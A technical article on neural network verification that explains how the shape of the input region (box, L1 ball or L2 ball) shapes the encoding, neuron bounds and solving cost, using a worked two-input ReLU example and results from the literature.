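# How the shape of the input region determines the arithmetic of a neural network verification query

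## The verification query and the place of the input region in it

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set, called the input region or sometimes the precondition. Whoever wants the proof has to choose this region. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, and a classifier can label an image correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by amounts a person would barely notice.

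*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property requires that the network's score for the advisory "clear of conflict" not exceed 1,500 whenever the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The conditions on distance and speed define the input region, and the limit on the score defines the acceptable outputs.

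The shape of the input region affects the arithmetic needed to answer the query. Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Such a network consists of flat pieces joined at creases. If the region also has flat sides, the whole problem involves only linear inequalities, which solvers handle exactly and fast, but a curved side introduces a nonlinear constraint.

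### From a property to a query

The property to be verified has the form "for every x in the input region X, the network's output N(x) is acceptable". Verifiers look for a violation, so the verification query is whether X contains an x for which N(x) is forbidden. Such an x is a counterexample, and if none exists, the correct verdict is "safe". The negated form suits a solver because x becomes a list of unknowns, and the region, the network and the forbidden outputs become constraints on those unknowns, which either have a common solution or do not.

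Tools share this convention. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current version of the standard file format, in which a query consists of network declarations followed by assertions about the input and output variables, with no "for every". In the field's annual competition, each specification defines a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool that returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) has therefore proved the property, though newcomers tend to take it to mean the opposite.

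The query can equivalently be written as a minimisation. A margin is a number computed from the output that is positive exactly when the output is acceptable. For a classifier, it can be the score of the right class minus the score of a wrong one, with one margin for each wrong class. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, defines the problem as finding the smallest margin over the region. If it is positive for every wrong class, no counterexample exists. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns "safe" or a counterexample. An incomplete one computes only a lower bound on the smallest margin. A positive bound proves safety, but a negative one leaves the question open.

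### Three norms and their balls

Many regions in this field are norm balls: all points within a given distance, the radius, of a centre. For a vector x with n entries the three usual ways of measuring its length are

- the L1 norm, ‖x‖₁ = |x₁| + … + |xₙ|;
- the L2 norm, ‖x‖₂ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean length;
- the L-infinity norm, ‖x‖∞ = the largest of |x₁|, …, |xₙ|.

In two dimensions the L1 ball is a diamond, the L2 ball a disc and the L-infinity ball a square. A box is any region that gives each input its own interval, so the L-infinity ball is the box with equal half-widths. The norms stand in a fixed order:

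‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₁ ≤ √n ‖x‖₂ ≤ n ‖x‖∞.

The inequality ‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖₂ holds because no entry's absolute value exceeds the length of the whole vector. Next, ‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₁ because squaring |x₁| + … + |xₙ| gives the sum of squares plus cross terms that are never negative. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖x‖₁ ≤ √n ‖x‖₂. Finally, ‖x‖₂ ≤ √n ‖x‖∞ because none of the n squares exceeds ‖x‖∞².

The L1 norm of a vector is at least its L2 norm, which is at least its L∞ norm, so at equal radius the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the box. If the box is verified safe, the L2 and L1 balls of the same radius are therefore safe too, and a counterexample in the L1 ball is a counterexample for all three. A safe verdict on a smaller region does not prove a larger one safe, and a counterexample in a larger region may lie outside the smaller ones. The difference in size grows with the number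 of inputs n. To contain a box of radius 0.1, an L2 ball must have radius at least 0.1√n and an L1 ball at least 0.1n, which for a 784-pixel image are 2.8 and 78.4.

### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to check by hand makes the differences concrete. It has inputs x₁ and x₂, two ReLUs and one output, the margin m:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₂ − x₁, m = 1.8 − ReLU(z₁) − ½ReLU(z₂).

The output is forbidden when m ≤ 0. The regions are the three balls of radius 1 round the origin.

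The ReLU is convex, and m is a constant minus positive multiples of ReLUs, so m is concave. This means that its value at a weighted average of points is at least the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every point of a polytope (a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities) is a weighted average of the polytope's corners, so m reaches its minimum at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to find it.

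At the four corners of the box, the margin m is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 at (1, 1), 0.8 at (−1, 1), and 1.8 at the other two. The network is therefore unsafe on the box, with (1, 1) as a counterexample. The diamond has its corners on the axes, where m is 0.3 at (0, 1), 0.8 at (1, 0), 1.3 at (−1, 0), and 1.8 at (0, −1), so its minimum is 0.3 and the network is safe. The disc has no corners, so any point on its rim is a candidate for the minimum. The minimum is 1.8 − √2.5 ≈ 0.219, at approximately (0.316, 0.949), so the network is safe on the disc as well.

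Since 1.8 − m doubles when the inputs double, the minimum of m over a box of radius r is 1.8 − 2r, and the network becomes unsafe on boxes at radius 0.9. The threshold is about 1.138 for L2 balls and 1.2 for L1 balls. Near such a threshold, small changes to the region can change the answer. At radius 0.8999 the network is safe on the box, but a checker that lets each input exceed its bounds by 0.001 would accept (0.9, 0.9), where m is 0, as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe this problem in earlier editions of the competition, where two tools with contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the input region but kept one of 10⁻⁴ on the outputs. A tool is not penalised for a counterexample that needs this output tolerance, but such a counterexample does not refute another tool's "unsat".

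### The ReLU as two linear cases

Linear real arithmetic consists of formulas over real variables built from linear equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Katz and colleagues state the restriction exactly: in any multiplication at least one factor must be a rational constant. The relation y = ReLU(z) fits, because it says

(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z < 0 and y = 0).

Everything else in a ReLU network is a weighted sum, so the query for the box is a formula in linear real arithmetic: −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, the equations for z₁ and z₂, a two-case formula for each ReLU, and 1.8 − y₁ − ½y₂ ≤ 0. It has the solution x₁ = x₂ = 1, y₁ = 2, y₂ = 0.

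An activation pattern sets each ReLU to either on or off. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and each setting is a linear inequality, such as z₁ ≥ 0. Together, these inequalities confine the input to one piece of the region. The example has four patterns, and the table gives the minimum margin on each piece.

| ReLU of z₁ | ReLU of z₂ | Margin on the piece | Box | L2 ball | L1 ball |
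|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1.8 − ½x₁ − 1.5x₂ | −0.2 | 0.219 | 0.3 |
| on | off | 1.8 − x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 | 0.386 | 0.8 |
| off | on | 1.8 + ½x₁ − ½x₂ | 0.8 | 1.093 | 1.3 |
| off | off | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

For the box and the diamond, each entry is the answer to a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear inequalities. With k ReLUs there can be 2ᵏ such programs. Katz and colleagues observed that general solvers given the two-case formulas do run through very many of them, which made the approach practical only for very small networks. But not every pattern has to occur. For an ℓ-layer network with d inputs and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a bound on the number of linear pieces that grows like n to the power (ℓ−1)d. This can be far below 2ᵏ when there are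 few inputs, but it doesn't help with images, which have thousands.

### The ReLU with one binary variable

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, has linear constraints and a linear objective, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. It has no "or", so a 0/1 variable has to make the choice between the cases. Suppose l ≤ z ≤ u holds for every input in the region, with l < 0 < u. These limits are the neuron bounds. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write y = ReLU(z) as

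y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

With a = 0, the third constraint forces y to 0, and the fourth reduces to z ≥ l, which always holds. With a = 1, the second and fourth together force y = z, and the third reduces to z ≤ u. This is called the "big-M" encoding, after the large constant M that older versions used in place of u and −l. If the bounds show that z never changes sign over the region, the neuron is linear there and needs no binary variable.

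On the box in the example, z₁ and z₂ both range from −2 to 2, so the encoding should use those bounds as its constants. On the diamond they range only from −1 to 1. Suppose an encoder keeps the box as the input region but uses the diamond's constants by mistake. The constraints then allow only inputs for which z₁ and z₂ are both between −1 and 1, which are exactly the inputs in the diamond. The solver finds a smallest margin of 0.3 and reports "safe", although the point (1, 1) is in the box and has a margin of −0.2. Bounds that are too narrow can therefore make the verdict false, whereas bounds that are too wide only make the solver slower.

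### Branch and bound

Width increases solving time because of how solvers handle the binary variables. They first let a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into a linear program. This replaces the graph of the ReLU with the triangle between that graph and the straight line joining its ends at z = l and z = u. The minimum of this relaxed problem is a lower bound on the true minimum. If it is positive, the region is safe. Otherwise the verifier picks a ReLU that the bounds leave undecided and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, in each of which that ReLU is exact. It discards every case whose bound is positive and splits the rest again. This method is called branch and bound, and *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the framework behind many state-of-the-art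 verifiers. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines it with fast bounding on graphics processors and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

On the disc, z₁ and z₂ lie between −√2 and √2, and the relaxed minimum is about −0.051, which is negative and so doesn't prove the disc safe. Splitting on z₁ gives an "off" case with bound 1.093, which is verified, and an "on" case with bound −0.011, which is not. Splitting the "on" case on z₂ gives the exact values 0.219 and 0.386 from the table. Both are positive, so the disc is safe. On the diamond, the same relaxation gives 0.3, so no split is needed.

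No known method avoids a blow-up in running time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that the query is NP-complete, using a reduction whose input region is just a box with every input between 0 and 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out gaps in the proof. The reduction encodes a logical formula, so it needs inputs near 0 or 1. The constraint meant to ensure this requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 gives 0 and passes. Requiring the sum to equal ε exactly, with ε below ½, leaves only 0 and 1. To prove membership in NP, Sälzer and Lange guess an activation pattern instead of an input and solve the remaining linear program, so the query takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. They also found that the query remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

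NP-completeness concerns the search for a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A "safe" verdict has no comparably short proof in general. The verifier Marabou 2.0 (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) can write out a proof, but it is a tree with a node for each state the search explored.

### Where the region enters

The query is hard even when the input region is as simple as a box. The region's shape does, however, change the work at three points of a verification run. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) contains a formulation that shows all three.

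The region appears in the query as a constraint, x ∈ X, and a solver can handle it exactly only if it accepts constraints of that kind. For an MILP, Tjeng and colleagues require the region to be a union of polyhedra (sets with flat sides).

The region determines the neuron bounds, which are computed before any search. Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this matters on a classifier of handwritten digits, with a box of radius 0.1 around each image. On average, only about 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs could change state within the box, and the mean query time was 3.52 seconds. When they instead computed the bounds over all valid images and imposed the box only afterwards, the mean time rose to 57.96 seconds, and the mean number of cases in the search tree rose from 1.91 to about 650. The answers remain correct because bounds that hold on a larger region also hold on a smaller region inside it.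 With the box used from the start but a single symmetric constant in place of l and u, the mean time was 4,598 seconds. Sälzer and Lange note that finite constants for the encoding are guaranteed in general only if the region limits every input.

Bound propagation also uses the input region in its last step. The method passes linear estimates backwards through the layers until the margin has a lower bound of the form a·x + c, where x is the input, and the verifier then minimises this bound over X. The top row of the table shows the same kind of calculation, where the minimum of 1.8 − ½x₁ − 1.5x₂ is −0.2, 0.219 or 0.3 depending on the shape of the region. Norm balls have a closed formula for the minimum of a linear function, which is one reason they are popular.

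### A ladder of arithmetic

Regions sort themselves by the most demanding constraint needed to write them down.

Input regions described by linear constraints require the simplest arithmetic. These include boxes, polytopes, and L1 balls, even though L1 balls are defined with absolute values. The network adds only case splits, so the whole query can be expressed in linear real arithmetic or as an MILP.

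An L2 ball adds one convex quadratic constraint, x₁² + … + xₙ² ≤ r², which turns the MILP into a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP). With a fixed activation pattern the problem is still convex, so every local minimum an optimiser finds is global. A solver for linear real arithmetic, however, can't handle the product x₁·x₁, and the formula belongs to nonlinear real arithmetic, which allows products of variables. The exact optimum can also be irrational. The disc's minimum, for example, is 1.8 − √2.5, while the optimum of a linear program with rational coefficients is always rational.

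General polynomial constraints define the hardest class of input regions. The ring 0.25 ≤ x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 is already in this class because its inner edge makes it nonconvex, and the problem can then remain hard even when the activation pattern is fixed. The grammar that Roy and colleagues give for VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a user multiply any two variables, so a file can state such a region, but a given verifier may not be able to handle it.

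## Boxes: an interval for each input

A box gives each input its own limits, lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, so no inequality involves more than one input. This keeps the query small, because solvers for linear constraints can store a limit on a single variable more efficiently than an inequality over several.

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, works on a table of equations (the tableau) and keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable. In the version that Katz and colleagues extend to ReLUs, an inequality such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 adds a new variable b, a new row b = x₁ + x₂ and the bound b ≤ 1. The inequality x₁ ≤ 1 needs no new row, because the solver can store it as the upper bound on x₁. A box around a 784-pixel image therefore sets 1,568 bounds and adds no rows. MILP solvers benefit in the same way, because they solve a linear program at each step of their search.

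A box also remains a box when a verifier clips it, whereas an L2 ball with a slice cut off is no longer an L2 ball. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so Tjeng and colleagues intersect the region around an image with that range. For a pixel of value 0.05 and a radius of 0.1, the interval from −0.05 to 0.15 becomes 0 to 0.15. This moves the box's centre and makes its sides unequal.

### Boxes in physical units

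The ACAS Xu networks show why boxes with unequal sides are useful. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. In the "clear of conflict" property from the previous section, the interval for the intruder's speed is 60 feet per second wide. The two angles may take any value in a full circle (2π radians), and the distance may go up to the largest value the networks accept. A single radius would not describe this region sensibly, because an L2 distance between two inputs would add square feet to square radians.

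Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, notes that it is common to scale all inputs to the same interval before training, for example −1 to 1. Scaling each input separately turns a box into another box. If input i has midpoint cᵢ and half-width wᵢ, the substitution xᵢ = cᵢ + wᵢtᵢ turns any box into the L-infinity ball of radius 1 in the new variables t, and the widths move into the weights of the first layer. Everything said below about L-infinity balls therefore also applies to ACAS Xu boxes. The input region for one of the ten standard ACAS Xu properties is a union of two boxes.

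### Interval propagation

The simplest way to bound the neurons is to push the box through the network. For a neuron z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the largest possible value uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative one. The smallest value uses the opposite limits. The ReLU never decreases, so it turns an interval from l to u into the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u), which becomes an input to the next layer. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that computing the bounds takes two forward passes through the network. One pass can carry the midpoints of the intervals and the other their half-widths.

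On the first layer this calculation is exact for a box, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, because the inputs vary independently and can all take their worst values together. In the running example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁ each range from −2 to 2. After that the method loses information. It puts both ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, so its lower bound on the margin m = 1.8 − ReLU(z₁) − ½ReLU(z₂) is 1.8 − 2 − 1 = −1.2, but the true minimum is −0.2. Reaching −1.2 would require z₁ = z₂ = 2, and therefore x₂ = 2, which is outside the box.

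The error tends to grow with depth. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) works through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. On the box [−2, 2] × [−1, 3], intervals put the output between −56 and 32, but the exact range is −33 to 18.89. To reach −56, the first ReLU in the first hidden layer would have to output 7 for one neuron in the second layer and 0 for the other at the same time.

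How weak interval bounds are depends partly on the network being checked. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, acknowledge that the bounds can be quite weak in general, but found that a network can adapt during training until its interval bounds are tight. They used this to train classifiers with better verified accuracy than more sophisticated methods had achieved.

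### The minimum of a linear function on a norm ball

Interval arithmetic treats every input region as a box. For balls other than boxes, a formula gives the exact range of any linear function. The same formula is the last step of the more precise bounding methods described below.

Let the ball have centre x₀ and radius ε, and write x = x₀ + d. Then a·x = a·x₀ + a·d. Only a·d depends on where x lies in the ball, so minimising a·x means minimising a·d over all d of length at most ε.

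- **L-infinity.** Each dᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε, independently of the rest. The best choice is −ε where aᵢ is positive and ε where it is negative, so the minimum is −ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) = −ε‖a‖₁.
- **L2.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a·d is at least −‖a‖₂‖d‖₂, which is at least −ε‖a‖₂. The vector d = −εa/‖a‖₂ reaches this value.
- **L1.** The absolute values of the dᵢ may add up to at most ε. Spending all of this on the input with the largest |aᵢ| gives the minimum, −ε‖a‖∞.

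In all three cases

min a·x = a·x₀ − ε‖a‖*,

where ‖a‖* is the dual norm: L1 for the L-infinity ball, L2 for the L2 ball and L-infinity for the L1 ball. The maximum is a·x₀ + ε‖a‖*. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, state the formula for every Lp ball with p ≥ 1, where the dual exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a box with unequal half-widths wᵢ and midpoint c, the minimum is a·c − (w₁|a₁| + … + wₙ|aₙ|).

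In the running example x₀ is the origin and ε is 1. The coefficients are (1, 1) for z₁ and (−1, 1) for z₂, and both vectors have L1 norm 2, L2 norm √2 and L-infinity norm 1. So z₁ and z₂ each range over [−2, 2] on the box, [−√2, √2] on the disc and [−1, 1] on the diamond. The differences grow with the number of inputs. A neuron that sums 784 pixels with weight 1 each can change by up to 78.4 in either direction on a box of radius 0.1, but by only 2.8 on the L2 ball of that radius and 0.1 on the L1 ball.

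### From neuron bounds to case splits

These ranges go straight into the big-M encoding as its constants l and u. On the box, the two constraints that use them become, for the first ReLU, y₁ ≤ 2a₁ and y₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − a₁). On the disc, √2 replaces the 2, and on the diamond 1 does. (An encoder that works in rational numbers has to round √2 upwards, to 1.415 for example, so that the bound stays valid.)

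These bounds also determine whether a ReLU needs a binary variable. Both ReLUs are undecided on all three regions, because z₁ and z₂ are 0 at the centre. If the centre moves to (0.8, 0.8), z₁ is 1.6 there, and its minimum is −0.4 on the box, about 0.186 on the disc and 0.6 on the diamond. The first ReLU then needs a binary variable on the box, but it is always active on the disc and the diamond, so the encoder can write y₁ = z₁ for those two regions.

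The digit classifier from the previous section, which had about 121 undecided ReLUs per image and a mean solving time of 3.52 seconds, was trained for provable robustness. Tjeng and colleagues also timed a network with the same architecture that its developers had trained on adversarial examples. It had about 546 undecided ReLUs and took 135.74 seconds. A third network had only 500 ReLUs, but 298 of them were undecided, and its mean time was 312 seconds. The number of undecided ReLUs and the number of wrong classes that the bounds could not rule out both predicted solving time better than the total number of ReLUs did.

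Tighter bounds take longer to compute. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with intervals and solve linear programs only for the neurons whose sign the intervals do not determine. When they used linear programs for every neuron from the start, the mean time on the first classifier rose from 3.52 to 7.77 seconds.

### Straight lines in place of the ReLU

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs, which intervals forget. It relies on the triangle that replaces an undecided ReLU in the relaxed problem. Ehlers gives its three inequalities:

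y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities are the two branches of the ReLU, and the third is the line joining its ends. A linear program can use all three, but linear bound propagation needs one upper line and one lower line for each neuron. The third inequality gives the upper line, and y ≥ αz gives a valid lower line for any α between 0 and 1.

To bound m from below on the box, the method goes through these steps:

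1. It writes the margin in terms of the ReLU outputs: m = 1.8 − y₁ − ½y₂.
2. It replaces each output by a line. Both coefficients are negative, so a lower bound on m needs upper bounds on y₁ and y₂. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is y ≤ ½z + 1, which gives m ≥ 0.3 − ½z₁ − ¼z₂. An output with a positive coefficient would get the lower line instead.
3. It substitutes the weights of the layer below, which gives m ≥ 0.3 − ¼x₁ − ¾x₂. In a deeper network, steps 2 and 3 repeat for each layer.
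4. It minimises the result over the region with the dual-norm formula: 0.3 − (¼ + ¾) = −0.7.

The table repeats the calculation for the other two balls.

| | Box | L2 ball | L1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of z₁ and z₂ | ±2 | ±1.414 | ±1 |
| Upper line for each ReLU | ½z + 1 | ½z + 0.707 | ½z + 0.5 |
| Linear lower bound on m | 0.3 − ¼x₁ − ¾x₂ | 0.739 − ¼x₁ − ¾x₂ | 1.05 − ¼x₁ − ¾x₂ |
| Dual norm of (¼, ¾) | 1 | 0.791 | 0.75 |
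| Resulting bound | −0.7 | −0.051 | 0.3 |
| True minimum | −0.2 | 0.219 | 0.3 |

The region's shape affects the result twice, through the neuron bounds and through the last step. A verifier that took the neuron bounds from the box and used the diamond only at the end would get 0.3 − 0.75 = −0.45. This is a valid lower bound, but it fails to prove the diamond safe. (On L2 balls in many dimensions the method has further losses, which a later section covers.)

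In a deeper network, the verifier first bounds every hidden neuron by treating each one in turn as the output. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

The slope α affects only the upper bound on m, since both ReLUs need their upper lines for the lower bound. Setting α = 0 for both ReLUs gives m ≤ 1.8, which is exact, while α = 1 gives only m ≤ 3.8. No fixed choice is best for every query. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that all slopes from 0 to 1 give equally tight lower lines for the neuron, and that tighter lines don't always lead to tighter bounds on the output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treat the slopes as free parameters and improve them by gradient steps on a graphics processor. With the neuron bounds held fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with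 the full triangles. Adjusting the neuron bounds at the same time can give a tighter bound.

### How good can neuron-by-neuron relaxation get?

The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of a ReLU between l and u. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) extends this to a whole layer. If the values entering the layer can lie anywhere in the box formed by their neuron bounds, the triangles together describe the smallest convex set that contains the layer's graph, so no convex relaxation of the layer can be tighter. The paper also proves that dual methods, which had seemed a possible way to avoid this limit, are subject to it too.

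Salman and colleagues computed that limit for real networks by solving a linear program for every neuron bound, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The improvement over a fast method was small. For one digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, at radius 0.1, an MILP solver with a one-hour time limit placed the share of images that were misclassified or had a counterexample between 16.25% and 34.37%. The fast method gave an upper bound of 71.34%, and the best possible triangles lowered this to 61.59%. On the digit networks without provably robust training, the radius that the relaxations could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which an attack succeeded, though this comparison used only ten images.

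"Optimal" has a limited meaning here. The box in the theorem is the box of values entering a layer, while the input region can be any convex set (the experiments all used L-infinity balls). The theorem also treats the values entering the layer as if they could vary independently, which they usually can't. For inputs in the example's box, |z₁| + |z₂| is never more than 2, so z₂ must be 0 whenever z₁ is 2. The triangle for the second ReLU still allows y₂ = 1 when z₂ = 0, which accounts for the whole difference between −0.7 and −0.2.

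Salman and colleagues list ways past the barrier: relaxations that treat several neurons together, and branch and bound, which removes the triangles one at a time. Their result also doesn't rule out tight bounds on networks trained to have them, and they cite the networks of Gowal and colleagues as an example.

### Splitting the box

Branch and bound can split on a ReLU or on an input. Splitting on the first ReLU cuts the box along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, and neither piece is a box. The dual-norm formula doesn't apply to such a piece, and using it on the whole box ignores the cut. Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound with these bounds alone is not complete, because it can't detect when a set of splits has no common solution. Their verifier solves a linear program to check for this, but only when necessary. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how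 later verifiers build the cuts into the bound with extra multipliers.

Halving the interval of one input gives two smaller boxes, so every method in this section still applies. In the example, halving the box at x₂ = 0 gives a lower half where z₁ and z₂ are both at most 1. Intervals alone give m ≥ 1.8 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.3 there, so this half is safe. Halving the upper half at x₁ = 0 gives two squares. On the left square, the second ReLU is always on and linear bound propagation gives m ≥ 1.3 − x₂ ≥ 0.3, so the square is safe. On the right square, where both inputs run from 0 to 1, the first ReLU is always on and the bound is 1.55 − ¾x₁ − 1.25x₂. Its minimum is −0.45, which is too low to prove the square safe.

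ACAS Xu has five inputs, so halving each input's interval once produces 32 boxes. A small colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 inputs, and halving each interval once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Xu and colleagues note that input splitting has worked for small problems with few inputs but can't scale to images like these. Their method splits on ReLUs instead.

The remaining square contains the counterexample. On a box, a linear bound always reaches its minimum at a corner, which the signs of its coefficients identify, and running the network there takes very little compute. The bound 1.55 − ¾x₁ − 1.25x₂ is smallest at (1, 1), where the network gives the forbidden margin of −0.2 from the previous section. The first bound on the whole box, 0.3 − ¼x₁ − ¾x₂, is smallest at the same corner, so a verifier can find the counterexample before splitting by testing that corner.

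## L1 balls: absolute values in linear arithmetic

The L1 ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every x with |d₁| + … + |dₙ| ≤ ε, where d = x − x₀. Linear arithmetic has no absolute value, so an encoder must rewrite this condition as linear inequalities. The number of inequalities depends on the encoding, because the ball has few corners but many flat sides.

In three dimensions the L1 ball is an octahedron, with 6 corners and 8 sides, whereas a cube has 8 corners and 6 sides. In n dimensions the ball is a cross-polytope with 2n corners, the points x₀ ± εeᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. It has 2ⁿ sides (facets), one for each choice of n plus or minus signs. A box has 2ⁿ corners and 2n facets. For a 784-pixel image, the L1 ball has 1,568 corners and about 10²³⁶ facets.

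In two dimensions both shapes have four of each, so the running example does not show this difference. The table shows how the corner margins from the first section, with their minimum of 0.3, follow from m = 1.8 − ReLU(z₁) − ½ReLU(z₂):

| Corner | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ | z₂ = x₂ − x₁ | ReLU(z₁) | ReLU(z₂) | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
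| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

If a concave margin like this one had 784 inputs, checking the corners would take 1,568 runs of the network on an L1 ball and 2⁷⁸⁴ on a box. Most networks do not have a concave margin, so the margin can be positive at every corner and still be negative inside the region. For example, the margin |x₁| + |x₂| − 0.5, which four ReLUs can compute, is 0.5 at every corner of the diamond and −0.5 at its centre.

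### Two sets of inequalities

The direct encoding uses the facets. Since |dᵢ| is the larger of dᵢ and −dᵢ, the sum |d₁| + … + |dₙ| is the largest of the 2ⁿ sums ±d₁ ± … ± dₙ. The ball is the set where every one of these sums is at most ε. For the diamond this gives

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, −x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.

All four constraints are necessary. Without the first, the region would include (1, 1), where the margin is −0.2, and a verifier would report a counterexample outside the diamond. The direct encoding is therefore infeasible for images.

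The usual encoding adds one auxiliary variable tᵢ for each input:

−tᵢ ≤ dᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i, and t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ ε.

This takes n extra variables and 2n + 1 inequalities, or 784 and 1,569 for the image. The inequalities describe the same ball. If x is in the ball, setting tᵢ = |dᵢ| satisfies all of them. Conversely, if some values of t satisfy them, then |dᵢ| ≤ tᵢ for every i, so |d₁| + … + |dₙ| ≤ t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ ε, and x is in the ball.

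The inequalities allow tᵢ to be larger than |dᵢ|. For the point (0.3, 0.2), t = (0.3, 0.2) and t = (0.5, 0.5) both work. This is harmless because a larger tᵢ only makes the radius constraint harder to satisfy. It causes errors if the constraint is reversed. If the region were all points at L1 distance at least 1 from the origin, encoded with t₁ + t₂ ≥ 1, a solver could pick t = (1, 1) at the origin and wrongly accept that point. That region is not convex, and encoding it exactly takes binary variables or case splits.

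The L1 ball needs no binary variables beyond those for the ReLUs, but it takes more computation than a box because each inequality between tᵢ and dᵢ involves two variables and so adds a row to a simplex solver's tableau. Tjeng and colleagues note that the L1 distance can also go into the objective of an MILP without extra integer variables. A solver then minimises t₁ + … + tₙ over the forbidden inputs to find the nearest counterexample, which in the running example is (0, 1.2), at distance 1.2.

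*Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (2023) gives a general encoding for Lp balls that reduces to this one when p = 1. It also gives a version that uses a product, x·y ≤ ε, where y is a new vector with entries between −1 and 1. This constraint defines the ball only if it holds for every such y. If y is an ordinary unknown, the solver can choose y = 0, which satisfies the constraint for any x.

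### The ball as a mixture of its corners

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes two descriptions of a polytope, one by its inequalities and one by its vertices. For a box in many dimensions the second is hopeless, but an L1 ball has only 2n vertices. Every point of the ball is a weighted average of them. With weight pᵢ on x₀ + εeᵢ and weight qᵢ on x₀ − εeᵢ, input i changes by

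dᵢ = ε(pᵢ − qᵢ),

where all the weights are at least 0 and add up to at most 1. Any weight left over goes to the centre. The set of such weights is a probability simplex.

The weights can replace x as the inputs of the network, because the substitution is linear and merges into the first layer. In the running example x₁ = p₁ − q₁ and x₂ = p₂ − q₂, so

z₁ = p₁ − q₁ + p₂ − q₂, z₂ = −p₁ + q₁ + p₂ − q₂.

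The later layers stay the same. The table compares the three descriptions for 784 inputs, leaving out limits on single variables.

| Description | Variables | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| One inequality per sign pattern | 784 | about 10²³⁶ |
| Auxiliary variables | 1,568 | 1,569 |
| Weights on the corners | 1,568 | 1 |

### A tighter bound for one neuron

*Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (Behl, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) showed that the simplex form also allows tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation. The triangle depends only on the range of the value entering a ReLU, but on a simplex a verifier also knows that value at every corner. Since the ReLU is convex, its output at a weighted average of the corners is at most the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners.

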